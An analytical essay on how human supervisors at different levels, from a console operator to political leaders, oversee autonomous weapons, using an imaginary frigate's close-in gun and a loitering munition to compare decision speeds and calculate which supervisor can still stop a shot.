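# Chains of supervision and speed of decision in the command of lethal machines

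## Who stands above a weapon that can fire on its own?

Some weapons, once switched on, can select a target and fire at it without a person ordering that shot. The automatic guns that defend warships against missiles are a familiar example. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, find that US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the papers of the Red Cross and campaigners for a ban all define an autonomous weapon in much the same way, as one that selects and engages targets without human intervention. "Lethal machine" is a plainer name for such a weapon.

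Armed forces place each of these machines under supervisors, which are people, and sometimes programs, with the power to authorise, veto, recall or limit what it does. The supervisors form a supervision chain, in which each one watches the one below, and a position in the chain is called a layer. The layers work at very different speeds. A ship may have only seconds to react to a missile flying low over the sea, while a minister's office can need hours to answer a question. A supervisor's rank is therefore a poor guide to whether that supervisor can stop a given shot.

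### A frigate and its gun

An imaginary frigate is patrolling a busy strait, some distance from the other ships of its group. It has an automatic gun on deck with its own radar, similar to the real US Phalanx, as the last defence against a missile that has got past everything else. Navies differ in their titles and procedures, but many ships would have roughly the same layers of supervision above the gun.

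The fire-control software is at the bottom of the chain. It picks out a track on the radar, compares the track's speed and course with stored criteria, and aims and fires the gun. A console operator in the operations room watches what the software has picked and can hold its fire with a key. The tactical action officer, in the same room, runs the whole fight, including the other sensors and weapons, and may use the ship's weapons on the captain's behalf. The captain is above them and answers for the ship. The group commander, on another vessel, directs several ships at once by radio and data link. Above the group commander are the staff officers and lawyers who wrote the rules of engagement, perhaps months ago, setting out when the ship may fire and at what. The political leadership that sent the frigate to the strait is at the top.

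### Four powers

If a supervisor has the power to authorise, the gun cannot fire until that supervisor gives permission. A supervisor with a veto can block a shot that would otherwise go ahead, and one with the power of recall can call off an attack that has already begun, for instance by cutting a burst short. The fourth power is to set limits beforehand, such as the arc within which the gun may fire or the kinds of target it may engage. The six supervisors on the frigate hold different combinations of these powers.

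| Layer | Authorise | Veto | Recall | Set limits beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Console operator | Only with the gun in manual mode | Yes, with the hold-fire key | Yes, with the same key | No |
| Tactical action officer | Yes, on the captain's behalf | Yes, by spoken order | Yes, by spoken order | Some: the gun's mode and arc of fire |
| Captain | Yes | Yes, by spoken order | Yes, by spoken order | Yes, in standing orders |
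| Group commander | Yes | By radio, if the message arrives in time | By radio, if the message arrives in time | Yes, for the whole group |
| Authors of the rules of engagement | No | No | No | Yes |
| Political leadership | In general terms | On paper | On paper | Yes, by approving the rules |

The people who write the rules hold only one of the four powers, but they may still affect more shots than anyone aboard. The operator can stop a particular shot but has no say in what counts as a target. A power can also be physically impossible for anyone to exercise. Nobody can call back a shell in flight, for example, and Hughes (2020) points out in *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control* that this has always been true of artillery.

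The supervision chain only partly overlaps with the chain of command, which formally sets out who may give orders to whom. The lawyers who draft the rules of engagement limit every shot, although they command nobody on the frigate. The ship's chief engineer outranks the console operator but has no authority over the gun. A program that can block the gun also belongs in the supervision chain, even though it has no rank.

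The "kill chain" is the sequence of steps from finding a target, through tracking it and deciding to attack, to firing and checking the result. It is distinct from the supervision chain, which is the series of supervisors above the gun. In automatic mode, the fire-control software can carry out almost the whole kill chain by itself, with all six supervisors still above it at every step.

### In, on and out of the loop

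Public argument about these weapons mostly uses a simpler vocabulary, which Hughes credits to a 2012 report by the campaign group Human Rights Watch. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon waits for that person's approval before it fires. A human is "on the loop" if the weapon fires by itself while the person watches and can stop it. If the person does nothing, the weapon fires when the human is on the loop (a veto rule) but not when the human is in the loop (a consent rule). With the human "out of the loop", the weapon selects targets and fires with no human input.

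"The human" is ambiguous because a weapon's chain of command includes several people. When the frigate's gun is in automatic mode, the operator is on the loop, but the captain, who is asleep, is out of the loop, and the group commander probably is too.

Hughes makes a different complaint, that the potential to intervene is irrelevant unless somebody does. On this view, a gun that fires while an operator silently watches has selected and engaged its target without human help, whatever the arrangement is called. This is a fair description of one shot but a less convincing way to judge supervision, because an operator who stays silent after checking the track is in a different position from one who never had time to look.

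### Ten levels of automation

Engineers were grading how people and computers share control long before diplomats took up autonomous weapons. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were working on remotely operated underwater robots. Nobody could yet build a machine to do the whole job, so they looked for ways to get part of the benefit of automation and laid out ten levels for dividing a decision between a person and a computer. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later book, the levels were a response to the common view at the time that a system was either automated or not, and were never meant as design guidance.

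The original table ran to three pages. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, give the condensed list that most people now cite, which runs as follows:

1. The person does everything, without help from the computer.
2. The computer lays out the full set of options.
3. The computer cuts the options down to a few.
4. The computer puts forward one option.
5. The computer carries out that option if the person approves.
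6. The computer gives the person a restricted time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, and has to tell the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts, and tells the person only on request.
9. The computer acts, and tells the person only if its program calls for it.
10. The computer decides and acts alone, ignoring the person.

The frigate's gun is at level 6 when it runs in automatic mode with an operator watching. In the 1978 table, the computer at this level "informs the human in plenty of time to stop it". The condensed list, which Johnson and colleagues adapted from later work by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, instead has "restricted time to veto". The two phrases are nearly opposite, and only the later one fits a gun facing a fast missile. Neither specifies a length of time, so level 6 includes both a ten-minute veto, which is long enough to wake the captain, and a one-second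 veto, which is barely long enough to find the key.

Sheridan and Verplank broke each level into elements: requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling the person about it. Johnson and colleagues also noticed that the table has no separate element for stopping, the power that matters most to someone watching an automatic gun. Level 6 makes little sense without such an element.

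### Five levels for weapons

*Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) adapted this kind of scale to weapons and cut it to five levels. Sharkey, then chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, had already argued in the chapter *Staying in the loop* (2016) for replacing talk of autonomy and semi-autonomy with levels of supervisory control. Under supervisory control, a person sets a machine its task and then monitors it. Sharkey hoped this change would make command and responsibility easier to trace. Amoroso and Tamburrini adopted the five levels with small changes and drew milder conclusions.

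| Level | Arrangement | Sharkey | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person studies the target, then starts the attack | Ideal | Default |
| 2 | A program offers several targets and a person picks | Acceptable if the person really deliberates | Default |
| 3 | A program picks the target and a person must approve | Unacceptable | Permissible for targets known in advance, or in structured settings where a person confirms that no civilians are present |
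| 4 | A program picks the target and a person can veto | Unacceptable | Possibly acceptable for defending occupied sites and vehicles |
| 5 | A program picks the target and attacks alone | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

Sharkey rejects level 3 because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Level 4 has the same fault and also puts the operator under time pressure, which leads to fast, automatic thinking that settles on one reading of an ambiguous picture and ignores missing evidence. Sharkey also argues that allowing an attack to proceed unless somebody objects reverses the presumptions in the laws of war that protect civilians.

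Amoroso and Tamburrini reply, in effect, that it depends on what the weapon is for. They name Phalanx among the systems for which human supervision and a veto might be enough, because it defends a place with people in it. The two positions are closer than they look in the table. Sharkey's objection is strongest when the object on the radar might be an airliner or a friendly aircraft. The exception for defensive guns is easiest to accept when the object is almost certainly a missile, but a frigate in a busy strait may face both situations.

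The later version also rewords level 4. Sharkey's human has "restricted time to veto", while the human in the later version "retains the power to override its choices and abort the attack", with no stated time limit. This adds a power of recall, but it also makes level 4 look stronger than it is on a ship under attack, where the human can abort only for as long as the missile's approach allows.

### Several supervisors, one scale

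The title of Sheridan and Verplank's table limited its levels of automation to "a single elemental decisive step". Later researchers extended the levels to whole systems and teams. Johnson and colleagues quote Sheridan as saying he was surprised at how seriously people took the published descriptions.

When the frigate's gun fires a burst in automatic mode, its level on the scale depends on the supervisor. It is at level 6 for the operator, level 7 for a captain who hears about the shot only after the burst, and level 8 for a group commander who would have to ask. Averaging the three numbers would be meaningless, so giving the gun a single level requires choosing one supervisor.

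Even the order of the levels is open to question. A computer that only gathers options seems to have less autonomy than one that selects among them. But Johnson and colleagues ask who really holds the power when the computer filters the options and the person has no other way of knowing what they were. The frigate's operator has this problem whenever the software determines which radar tracks appear on the screen.

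Shneiderman (2020) objects to putting automation and human control on a single dimension, because more automation need not mean less human control. He measures them on separate axes and aims for a high score on both. This is an improvement for someone designing one console, but it still measures human control on a single axis, whereas the table of the frigate's six supervisors has twenty-four entries.

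Sheridan (1984) anticipated this difficulty in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*. He added a second person, also entitled to give commands, to a diagram of one operator with a computer and a decision aid, and called the result a "much more complex situation". That second person was a fellow member of the team, whereas the frigate's supervisors are ranked one above another, and most of them can control the gun only through somebody else.

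### Hughes's layers of control

Hughes pictures control as concentric circles rather than a ladder, with the weapon at the centre and four "layers of control" around it. Political control covers the decision to fight with autonomous weapons at all. Procurement control belongs to the reviewers who examine a weapon and approve it for particular situations. Technical control belongs to the developers, who settle how the weapon recognises targets and civilians. Tactical control belongs to the users, who decide how to employ it in an attack. Hughes argues that if the people in every layer apply the law correctly, the weapon will have only the freedom that the law permits.

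Procurement is the least familiar of the four. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that have joined it to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers set requirements for manufacturers, test the weapon, and write guidance for its use. They might approve the frigate's automatic mode for the open sea but forbid it near a harbour.

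Hughes's example of a system that should have failed such a review is the American bombing of the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the supply route through Laos and Cambodia, during the Vietnam War. The US Air Force dropped sensors along the trail to detect moving troops. At first, forward air controllers confirmed the targets by eye. From October 1969 a computer analysed the sensor signals, and a team of three evaluated the analysis and recommended when and where to strike. People still supervised the computer, but they had nobody who could look at the target. Civilians, cattle, elephants and even the wind set off the sensors, and air strikes followed.

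The circles, when applied to the frigate, include programmers and reviewers, whom the ship's own list of layers leaves out. They also put the operator, the tactical action officer, the captain and the group commander into the single layer of tactical control, although those four are the only people with much chance of stopping an imminent shot. Amoroso and Tamburrini make a related criticism of a Dutch proposal, the "wider loop", which counts planning decisions as human control. They argue that it helps little with targets that appear after the weapon is already in action. Hughes answers that existing law does not require control at the moment of attack. That may well be right as an account of legal responsibility, but anyone asking whether the captain can still stop the gun has to consider the four tactical supervisors separately and know how long each of them needs.

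## How fast does each layer work, and why do the speeds differ?

A layer's tempo is how quickly it completes one cycle of observing, deciding and acting. A single figure for tempo would leave out a lot, so it helps to measure three durations separately. Cycle time is the interval between one decision and the next. The planning horizon is how far ahead the layer's current plan reaches. The age of information is how long ago a person or a sensor recorded the facts the layer is now acting on.

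On the imaginary frigate, the console operator might check the screen every second or two, plan only as far ahead as the missile's arrival, and work from a radar picture about a second old. The group commander might reposition the ships every few hours, plan for the next day, and rely on reports that are several minutes old.

All three times tend to lengthen towards the top of a chain, but one can be short while another is long. In *Tactical Generals*, Singer (2009) quotes an Air Force officer in the Middle East whose information could have saved lives but "sat in someone's e-mail queue for six hours". The headquarters may have been making decisions every few minutes, but its information on this matter was six hours out of date.

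### Seven horizons for one vehicle

Engineers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) assigned a speed to every layer of 4D/RCS, a control architecture they designed for the US Army's experimental unmanned vehicles. A control architecture sets out the parts of a control system and how orders and reports pass between them. *4D/RCS* (Albus, Huang and colleagues, 2002) describes a design that closely follows the existing military hierarchy, to make the system easy for human commanders to understand. Each layer takes a task from the layer above, breaks it into smaller tasks for the layer below, and checks the results against its plan.

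Albus and Barbera, in *RCS*, a shorter account of the same architecture, give seven layers with these planning horizons:

| Layer | What it plans | Planning horizon | Multiple of the horizon below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battalion | The daily schedule of tasks | 24 hours | 12 |
| Platoon | Tasks relative to distant objects, for several sections | 2 hours | 12 |
| Section | Tasks relative to nearby objects, for a group of vehicles | 10 minutes | 12 |
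| Vehicle | The task of one whole vehicle | 50 seconds | 10 |
| Subsystem | One function of the vehicle, such as finding a path clear of obstacles | 5 seconds | 10 |
| Primitive | Steering and speed | 0.5 seconds | 10 |
| Servo | The output of individual motors and other actuators | 0.05 seconds | – |

Each horizon is ten or twelve times as long as the one below it, so six steps lead from a twentieth of a second to a day, a factor of about 1.7 million.

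The figures for the upper layers are only approximate. Albus and colleagues insert a company between the platoon and the battalion and give the three units planning horizons of 1, 5 and 24 hours, so the horizon grows about fivefold at each step from platoon to battalion, rather than tenfold. An earlier version, *4-D/RCS* (Albus, 1997), gave the top three layers horizons of five minutes, an hour and a day. All these accounts offer their numbers as illustrations. The tenfold spacing is a designer's rule of thumb, not a measurement of how real battalions work.

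The horizon also determines the cycle time. Each layer makes a new plan within about a tenth of its horizon. The servo layer does this every 5 milliseconds and the battalion at least every two hours. Between plans, a program called an executor compares what is happening with the plan and makes small corrections. If it cannot correct an error, the error passes up to a layer that can change the plan.

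The battalion commander can intervene at any time, even with a 24-hour horizon, because the design includes an operator interface at every layer. A person can use it to halt the vehicle, verify a target or authorise the use of weapons. How soon such an order takes effect depends on the delay that each step up and down the chain adds, which is a separate calculation.

The top three layers in the table are software copies of a vehicle's section, platoon and battalion. Each vehicle carries these copies because it is often out of radio contact on the battlefield, and they estimate what the real headquarters would order. Albus expected a copy to make the same decisions as the real unit to the extent that the two held the same information. The copy keeps its cycle time and horizon when contact is lost, but its information becomes more outdated the longer the vehicle is out of contact. It would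 not have, for example, a later order from the real commander placing a village off limits.

### Why not run every layer at the same speed?

The speeds differ partly to keep each layer's workload manageable. A battalion commander who tried to follow every motor in 160 vehicles would have no time to command the battalion. In 4D/RCS, every layer makes plans of roughly the same number of steps, with longer steps for longer horizons. The maps scale the same way. The primitive layer's map covers 5 metres in 4-centimetre cells, the subsystem's covers 50 metres in 40-centimetre cells, and the vehicle's covers 500 metres in 4-metre cells. Each map is 125 cells across, so no layer has to handle both a wide area and fine detail.

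This only works if the upper layer can safely ignore most of the detail. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, explained when it can. He imagined a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates its rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first, every cubicle has a different temperature. After several hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

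Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. Each room behaves almost independently over a short period. The rooms affect one another over a long period, but only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough. The speeds differ because the connections differ in strength. For example, a building might have two rooms of two cubicles each, with every cubicle touching one neighbour through a partition and another through a wall. If heat crosses the partitions a hundred times as easily as the walls, each room evens out a hundred times as fast as the building does.

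He thought organisations probably behave the same way, since people deal mostly with their own department. He also mentioned the common belief that higher-ranking executives plan further ahead, though he gave no data for it. On the frigate, the group commander needs to know whether the gun works and how much ammunition remains, but can ignore the thousands of small movements that keep the gun pointing at a track.

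A shot at the wrong target breaks this pattern. In Simon's example, each room can be studied without tracking the details of the others because those details average out before they reach the next room. The effects of hitting an airliner don't average out, and within the hour the political leadership has to deal with a decision the bottom layer made in a second. Near-decomposability is therefore a good reason to let the fast layers aim, but a much weaker reason to let them choose the target.

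### Inner and outer loops

Control engineers also keep the speeds apart for stability. A control loop measures an error, acts to reduce it, and measures again. Engineers often put one loop inside another. In an autopilot from an MIT OpenCourseWare course (2004), the inner loop holds the aircraft's roll angle, and the outer loop chooses the angle needed to reach the heading. The inner loop has to settle well before the outer loop corrects it. In *Small Unmanned Aircraft*, Beard and McLain (2012) advise making each successive outer loop slower, typically by a factor of ten or more. The inner loop then seems to respond instantly at the outer loop's pace, so the designer can treat it as perfect.

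A small calculation shows what happens otherwise. Suppose that each second the frigate's gun closes half the gap between its present bearing and its final resting point. The mount is slightly out of line, so the gun comes to rest 2 degrees short of any bearing it receives. The target is 10 degrees to the right. A supervisor orders 10 degrees, watches the gun, and adds whatever error remains to the order. A corrected order takes one second to reach the motor. If *y* is the gun's bearing and *c* is the ordered bearing, then:

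- each second, the new *y* = *y* + ½(*c* − 2 − *y*)
- at each correction, the new *c* = *c* + (10 − *y*)

The motor is the inner loop and the supervisor is the outer loop. The table gives the gun's bearing, in degrees, under a supervisor who corrects every second and one who corrects every ten seconds.

| Time (seconds) | Correction every second | Correction every 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
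| 2 | 11.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 20.3 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 11.6 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 12 | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| 14 | 16.2 | 9.9 |
| 16 | 2.7 | 10.0 |
| 18 | 1.9 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 15.3 | 10.0 |

The hasty supervisor sees an error of 10 degrees before the gun has moved and raises the order to 20. A second later the error is still 6 degrees, so the supervisor raises the order to 26. The gun then swings far past the target, the supervisor overcorrects the other way, and the bearing oscillates indefinitely between about 0 and 20 degrees. The patient supervisor waits until the gun has come to rest at 8 degrees, then adds the missing 2 and needs no further correction.

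A longer delay makes this worse. If the hasty supervisor's orders take two seconds to reach the motor instead of one, the swings grow by about 12 per cent every second. Adding only an eighth of the error each second stops the oscillation, but these smaller corrections also slow the outer loop.

Albus and colleagues give stability as a reason for spacing their layers, and engineers still design this way. *Incremental Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion based Control of a Generic Hypersonic Vehicle (GHAME)* (Mueller, Theodoulis and Sarras, 2026) describes a controller with separate time scales for a simulated hypersonic vehicle. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) treats layers that run at different rates as a pattern common to natural and engineered systems, with feedback control at the bottom running fastest.

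The rule applies to supervisors who steer by making repeated corrections. A captain who adjusts the gun's aim every second can make it unstable, because each correction arrives while the gun is still responding to the last one. Pressing the hold-fire key once does not cause this problem, so stability is no reason to slow the captain's veto.

### Days to plan, minutes to strike

Human headquarters also run slow and fast cycles at once. In the air tasking cycle, an air headquarters turns a commander's aims into a list of targets, matches aircraft and weapons to them, and issues the order that the crews fly. Each day's order takes several days to prepare, so the staff always have several in progress. Dynamic targeting is a faster process for targets that turn up too late for the order, such as a missile launcher that has just left its shelter, and may take only minutes in an urgent case.

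Staffs commonly divide their work into three time horizons: "what is" (the current operation), "what if" (how it might soon change) and "what's next" (the operation after it). Desclaux and Prebot, in *Command and Control at the Autonomy and Cognitive Era*, describe these horizons as nested and running at different speeds. They also distinguish a slow process, which turns strategy into tasks, from a short loop, which gathers information on a fleeting target and decides what to do about it. The slow process has priority because every strike should serve the overall strategy. They would give machines more autonomy in the short loop, but only if that loop stays "totally enslaved" to the slow process.

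Desclaux, a retired general who advises the defence company Thales Raytheon Systems, and Prebot, a doctoral student, think the traditional cycle is too slow for targets that hide and move. They want software to speed up planning and assessment, and they hope a cycle with several tempos could become a more continuous process. This is partly plausible, because much of the delay is staff work that software could shorten. But a headquarters also has to wait for the enemy to react and for the effects of a strike to become visible, and faster computers do not shorten that wait. A staff that revised its strategy after every strike would, like the hasty supervisor, be making corrections before it had seen the results.

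### Generals at the junior tempo

Live video lets people near the top of a chain work at the speed of people near the bottom. Singer describes a four-star general who spent two hours watching video from a Predator drone. The general saw two insurgent leaders enter a compound, watched armed men come and go, and concluded that the compound was a legitimate target. He ordered the strike and then chose the size of the bomb. Singer calls such officers "tactical generals".

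Senior commanders were tempted to control distant operations long before drones. During the Crimean War, generals in England used the telegraph to send daily plans to the front. Defense One (2017) reports that Prussian generals grumbled about constant telegrams from headquarters, and argues that every improvement in information technology has brought more central control. In 1975, during the rescue of the American cargo ship Mayaguez, the commander on the scene received so much advice from Washington that he switched his radios off.

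Commanders can have reasonable grounds for stepping in. Singer concedes that commanders know their own intent best, and that those who follow events closely can adapt the plan as events change. The general with the Predator feed also expected to answer for any civilian deaths and wanted to be sure of the target first.

In *The Micromanagement Myth and Mission Command*, Lamb (2020) reviewed civilian oversight of American military operations since the Second World War and concluded that too little supervision had done far more harm than too much. He counts the intervention in Somalia, which others cite as a warning against meddling, as a failure of oversight. He also argues that fear of micromanagement seems to have discouraged senior officers in Iraq and Afghanistan from imposing successful tactics on their brigade commanders. Lamb's evidence is mostly about the results of whole operations,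 so it supports active supervision broadly more than it supports having a general choose which bomb to use.

Singer's main objection is that generals who do a captain's job neglect their own work, and the captain cannot do it for them. Live information can also mislead commanders. During Operation Anaconda in Afghanistan in 2002, American commanders watched live video of al-Qaeda fighters crossing a mountain and took them for Americans, because their plan called for Americans to be there. In the invasion of Iraq a year later, General Tommy Franks saw no Iraqi units near some of his troops on an electronic map and concluded that the troops were idle. The troops were in a fierce battle with irregular fighters whose groups were too small to appear on the map. In both cases, the information was current but incomplete.

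Several senior officers can also give orders to the same subordinate at once. One Marine officer in Afghanistan received orders from three commanders: to seize a town 50 miles away, to seize only the road outside it, and to do nothing beyond patrolling within five miles of his base. A drone squadron commander worried that lieutenants who learn to leave decisions to headquarters will one day be generals without experience of making them. CEPA, a think tank, adds that constant radio traffic and video links help the enemy find and attack command posts.

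Many American officers share these worries. General Mark Milley, then the US Army's chief of staff, said that overspecifying what subordinates do would lose wars (Breaking Defense, 2017). According to the Marine Corps Association's *Decentralized Decision Making*, two decades of uninterrupted communications and drone video have moved decisions several levels too high. The same networks can also give junior officers the wider picture. War on the Rocks' *Technology-Enabled Mission Command* describes General Stanley McChrystal's "shared consciousness and empowered execution" as an exception to the usual pattern of technology restraining subordinates.

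Lamb's own test largely settles the dispute. Senior leaders should override a subordinate only when their wider view reveals a danger to the whole enterprise that the subordinate cannot see. In the terms used here, they should step in when their longer horizon matters to the decision. The general with the Predator feed had some claim to decide whether to strike a compound that might hold civilians, since the consequences could reach well beyond that day. He had much less claim to choose the bomb, which his pilots probably understood better. He was also lucky that the target stayed in place for the two hours he took to decide.

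## Which supervisor can still stop a shot?

The general watching the Predator feed could take two hours because the strike would not happen without him. In automatic mode, the frigate's gun fires even if its supervisors have not yet reached a decision. Anyone who wants to stop a shot has to act within the intervention window, which runs from the first moment a supervisor could know the shot is coming to the point of no return, the last moment at which a command can still stop it.

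### Adding up the delays

Six things have to happen inside the window. A sensor detects the target, the data travels to the supervisor, and the supervisor notices it, judges it and gives an order. The order then has to take effect, which may mean pressing a key near the gun or sending a signal to a missile hundreds of kilometres away. A layer can stop the shot only if:

sensing + transmitting + noticing + judging + ordering + taking effect < intervention window

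The last delay, between an action and its effect, is easy to forget. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022) to estimate whether reactor crews can act in time. The method counts the time until the plant has cooled, not just until somebody starts the cooling. It also counts the time a decision spends passing through "authorization chains".

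The delays accumulate as a question passes upward. An operator who is unsure about a track has already spent some seconds on it before asking the tactical action officer, who may spend several more before asking the captain. The captain's answer then has further to travel back to the gun. Two sums describe the process:

- time at which the question reaches the next layer = time it reached this layer + this layer's judging + passing it on
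- total delay for a layer = time the question reached it + its own judging + the order's journey back to the weapon

The highest layer in reach is the most senior supervisor whose total delay still fits inside the window. If the operator spends ten extra seconds on a track, every layer above has ten seconds fewer. If somebody fails to pass the question on, the delay is effectively infinite. According to War on the Rocks' *Red Sky in Morning*, when an Iraqi jet attacked the US frigate Stark in 1987, a lookout reported an incoming missile, but nobody told the tactical action officer, and the missile hit seconds later.

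### A missile over the horizon

A missile flying just above the waves stays hidden behind the curve of the earth until it is quite close. In ordinary weather, a radar can see it from about 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height) kilometres away, with both heights in metres. If the imaginary frigate's radar is 20 metres up and the missile is at 5 metres, that is 4.12 × (√20 + √5), or about 28 km. Shipbuilders can't do much to extend this distance. Boord and Hoffman point out in *Missile Defense Problem* that doubling the horizon for a very low missile takes a radar four times as high.

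A missile at Mach 0.9 covers the 28 km in about 90 seconds, and one at Mach 2.5 takes about 32. The faster case is realistic, since crews have less than a minute against supersonic sea-skimmers, according to *Aerial targets*, a page by QinetiQ, which makes practice targets for navies.

The gun needs some of that time. According to the National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001), Phalanx has a range of 5 km but is not very effective beyond a few kilometres. Suppose the first shells must meet the missile 2 km from the frigate. At Mach 0.9, the missile would cover those last 2 km in 6.5 seconds, and the shells take about 1.8 seconds to get there, so the gun has to open fire roughly 8 seconds before the missile would hit. That leaves a window of 82 seconds. At Mach 2.5, the window is 28 seconds.

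Published figures for how long each supervisor takes are rare, so most of the delays below are assumptions, but two have some basis in evidence. The 3 seconds for the operator to notice is about the average time drivers need to take back control from an automated car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports an average of 2.72 seconds from an earlier analysis, in which study means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The 12 seconds for the captain to judge is the middle of a range that Vice Admiral Brad Cooper gave to the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. In Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, he says that a destroyer captain has about 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot down a ballistic missile. This is the time available to captains, which may be less than they would like.

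| Layer | Question arrives after | Judging | Order reaches the gun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Console operator | 7 s (4 for a firm radar track, 3 to notice it) | 5 s | 1 s | 13 s |
| Tactical action officer | 15 s (after a 3 s spoken report) | 5 s | 3 s | 23 s |
| Captain, in the operations room | 23 s (after a 3 s spoken report) | 12 s | 5 s | 40 s |
| Group commander, by radio | 50 s (after a 15 s radio call) | 30 s | 15 s | 95 s |
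| Political leadership | Hours | Hours | Minutes | Hours |

The captain is the highest supervisor who can still stop a shot against the slower missile, because the group commander would be 13 seconds too late. Against the faster missile, the highest who can do so is the tactical action officer, who has 5 seconds to spare.

Whether a supervisor can still stop a shot depends on where they are as well as on their rank. A captain who needs an extra minute to wake up and reach a telephone takes 100 seconds, which is too long in both cases. A group commander who is already watching the same track over a data link doesn't have to wait for three other people to pass the question up. With 3 seconds for the link and 3 to notice the track, the total falls to 55 seconds, which fits the slower missile's window. But this commander is directing several ships and would have to be looking at the right track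 at the right moment.

These windows are generous because they assume that the radar picks up the missile as soon as it crosses the horizon. Stray radar echoes near land shorten the detection range, as do missiles that reflect little radar energy (Ousborne, 1993, *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*). If the radar first detects the missile at 5 km, the window is 8 seconds at Mach 0.9 and less than 2 at Mach 2.5. Nobody on the frigate, not even the operator, can stop the shot in that time. The US Navy has this situation in mind when it describes such guns as providing automated responses faster than human reactions (Kunstmann, 2025, *Close-in Weapons Systems*).

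*US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) reports that in January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi missile about 1.6 km away in the Red Sea. At the speed Tollast gives for such missiles, around 1,100 km/h, it was about five seconds from the ship. American destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles (about 13 km) or more, according to The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*. A defence official would not tell Military Times why this one got so close.

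A supervisor would most want to spare a friendly aircraft, which usually allows more time because it flies higher. By the same formula, an aircraft at 600 metres comes into view at 119 km, and at 900 km/h it would take nearly eight minutes to reach the frigate. That leaves ample time to consult the group commander, provided that somebody raises the question early.

With longer-range defences, every second of discussion lets the missile get closer before it is intercepted, even when there is still time to shoot. If a missile at speed *v* first appears at distance *R*, and an interceptor at speed *u* leaves *t* seconds later, they meet at a distance of (*R* − *vt*) × *u*/(*u* + *v*) from the ship. Boord and Hoffman's example has *R* = 56 km, a ten-second reaction time and an interceptor flying at Mach 1. The interceptor meets a Mach 1 missile about 26 km away and a Mach 3 missile about 11 km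 away. If consulting the captain raised the delay to 40 seconds, those distances would fall to 21 km and less than 4 km. There is still time to consult the captain about the Mach 3 missile, but the ship would probably lose its chance of a second shot.

### Twenty minutes over a battlefield

A loitering munition is a small flying bomb that can circle over an area before it attacks. The Switchblade 300 Block 20, which one soldier can launch from a tube, stays up for at least 20 minutes. AeroVironment's *Switchblade® 300 Block 20* gives a cruising speed of 101 km/h, a sprint speed of 161 km/h and a range of 30 km with a special antenna. The Switchblade's operator chooses the target. A version that performed the same but chose its own targets would be a lethal machine.

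Supervisors would almost always have less than 20 minutes to intervene. If the search area is 10 km away, the munition takes six minutes to get there. If it then takes four minutes to find a vehicle that matches its target description, it has ten minutes of flight left. How much of that time supervisors can use depends on whether the munition circles first or dives at once.

Suppose also that the operator needs 15 seconds to stop an attack, a company commander 90 seconds, a battalion headquarters 6 minutes, and a division headquarters with a lawyer 25 minutes.

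| Situation | Intervention window | Highest layer in reach |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the vehicle after ten minutes, then circles | About 10 minutes | Battalion headquarters |
| Flies 30 km, finds the vehicle on arrival, then circles | About 2 minutes | Company commander |
| Dives as soon as it finds the vehicle, from 1 km away | 22 seconds | Operator |

The division headquarters can never stop the shot, because its answer takes longer than the munition can fly. Better batteries increase the time over the target area by a larger proportion than they increase total flight time. Breaking Defense (2023) notes that raising the Switchblade's endurance from 15 to 20 minutes gives operators about a third more time. If the area is six minutes away, the time over it rises from 9 minutes to 14, or by more than half.

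The vehicle may drive away while the munition circles, so an army that wants more hits will be tempted to let the munition dive early, leaving the operator to decide alone. The think tank ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposes a legal minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation of a lethal attack and the attack itself. Commanders could waive it, and it would not apply to defences against incoming munitions, where physics limits the time to respond. On the assumptions above, a five-second delay would stop a machine from attacking instantly, but it would be too short for even the operator to stop the shot, let alone a more senior supervisor.

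### A strike planned a day ahead

A cruise missile strike seems to give every supervisor time to intervene. The American Tomahawk does not count as a lethal machine here, because people choose its target before launch, but it shows how long supervisors can have to stop a strike and how quickly that time can shrink.

Suppose the frigate's group plans to launch a Tomahawk 24 hours from now at a building 900 nautical miles away, roughly the range Defense Industry Daily's *Tomahawk's Chops* reports for the Block IV. At an assumed 880 km/h, the flight takes nearly two hours. Suppose the ship's captain needs 5 minutes to stop the strike, the group commander 45 minutes, a theatre headquarters with lawyers 4 hours, and the political leadership 12 hours. If the plan lists a hospital by mistake, all four have time to catch the error.

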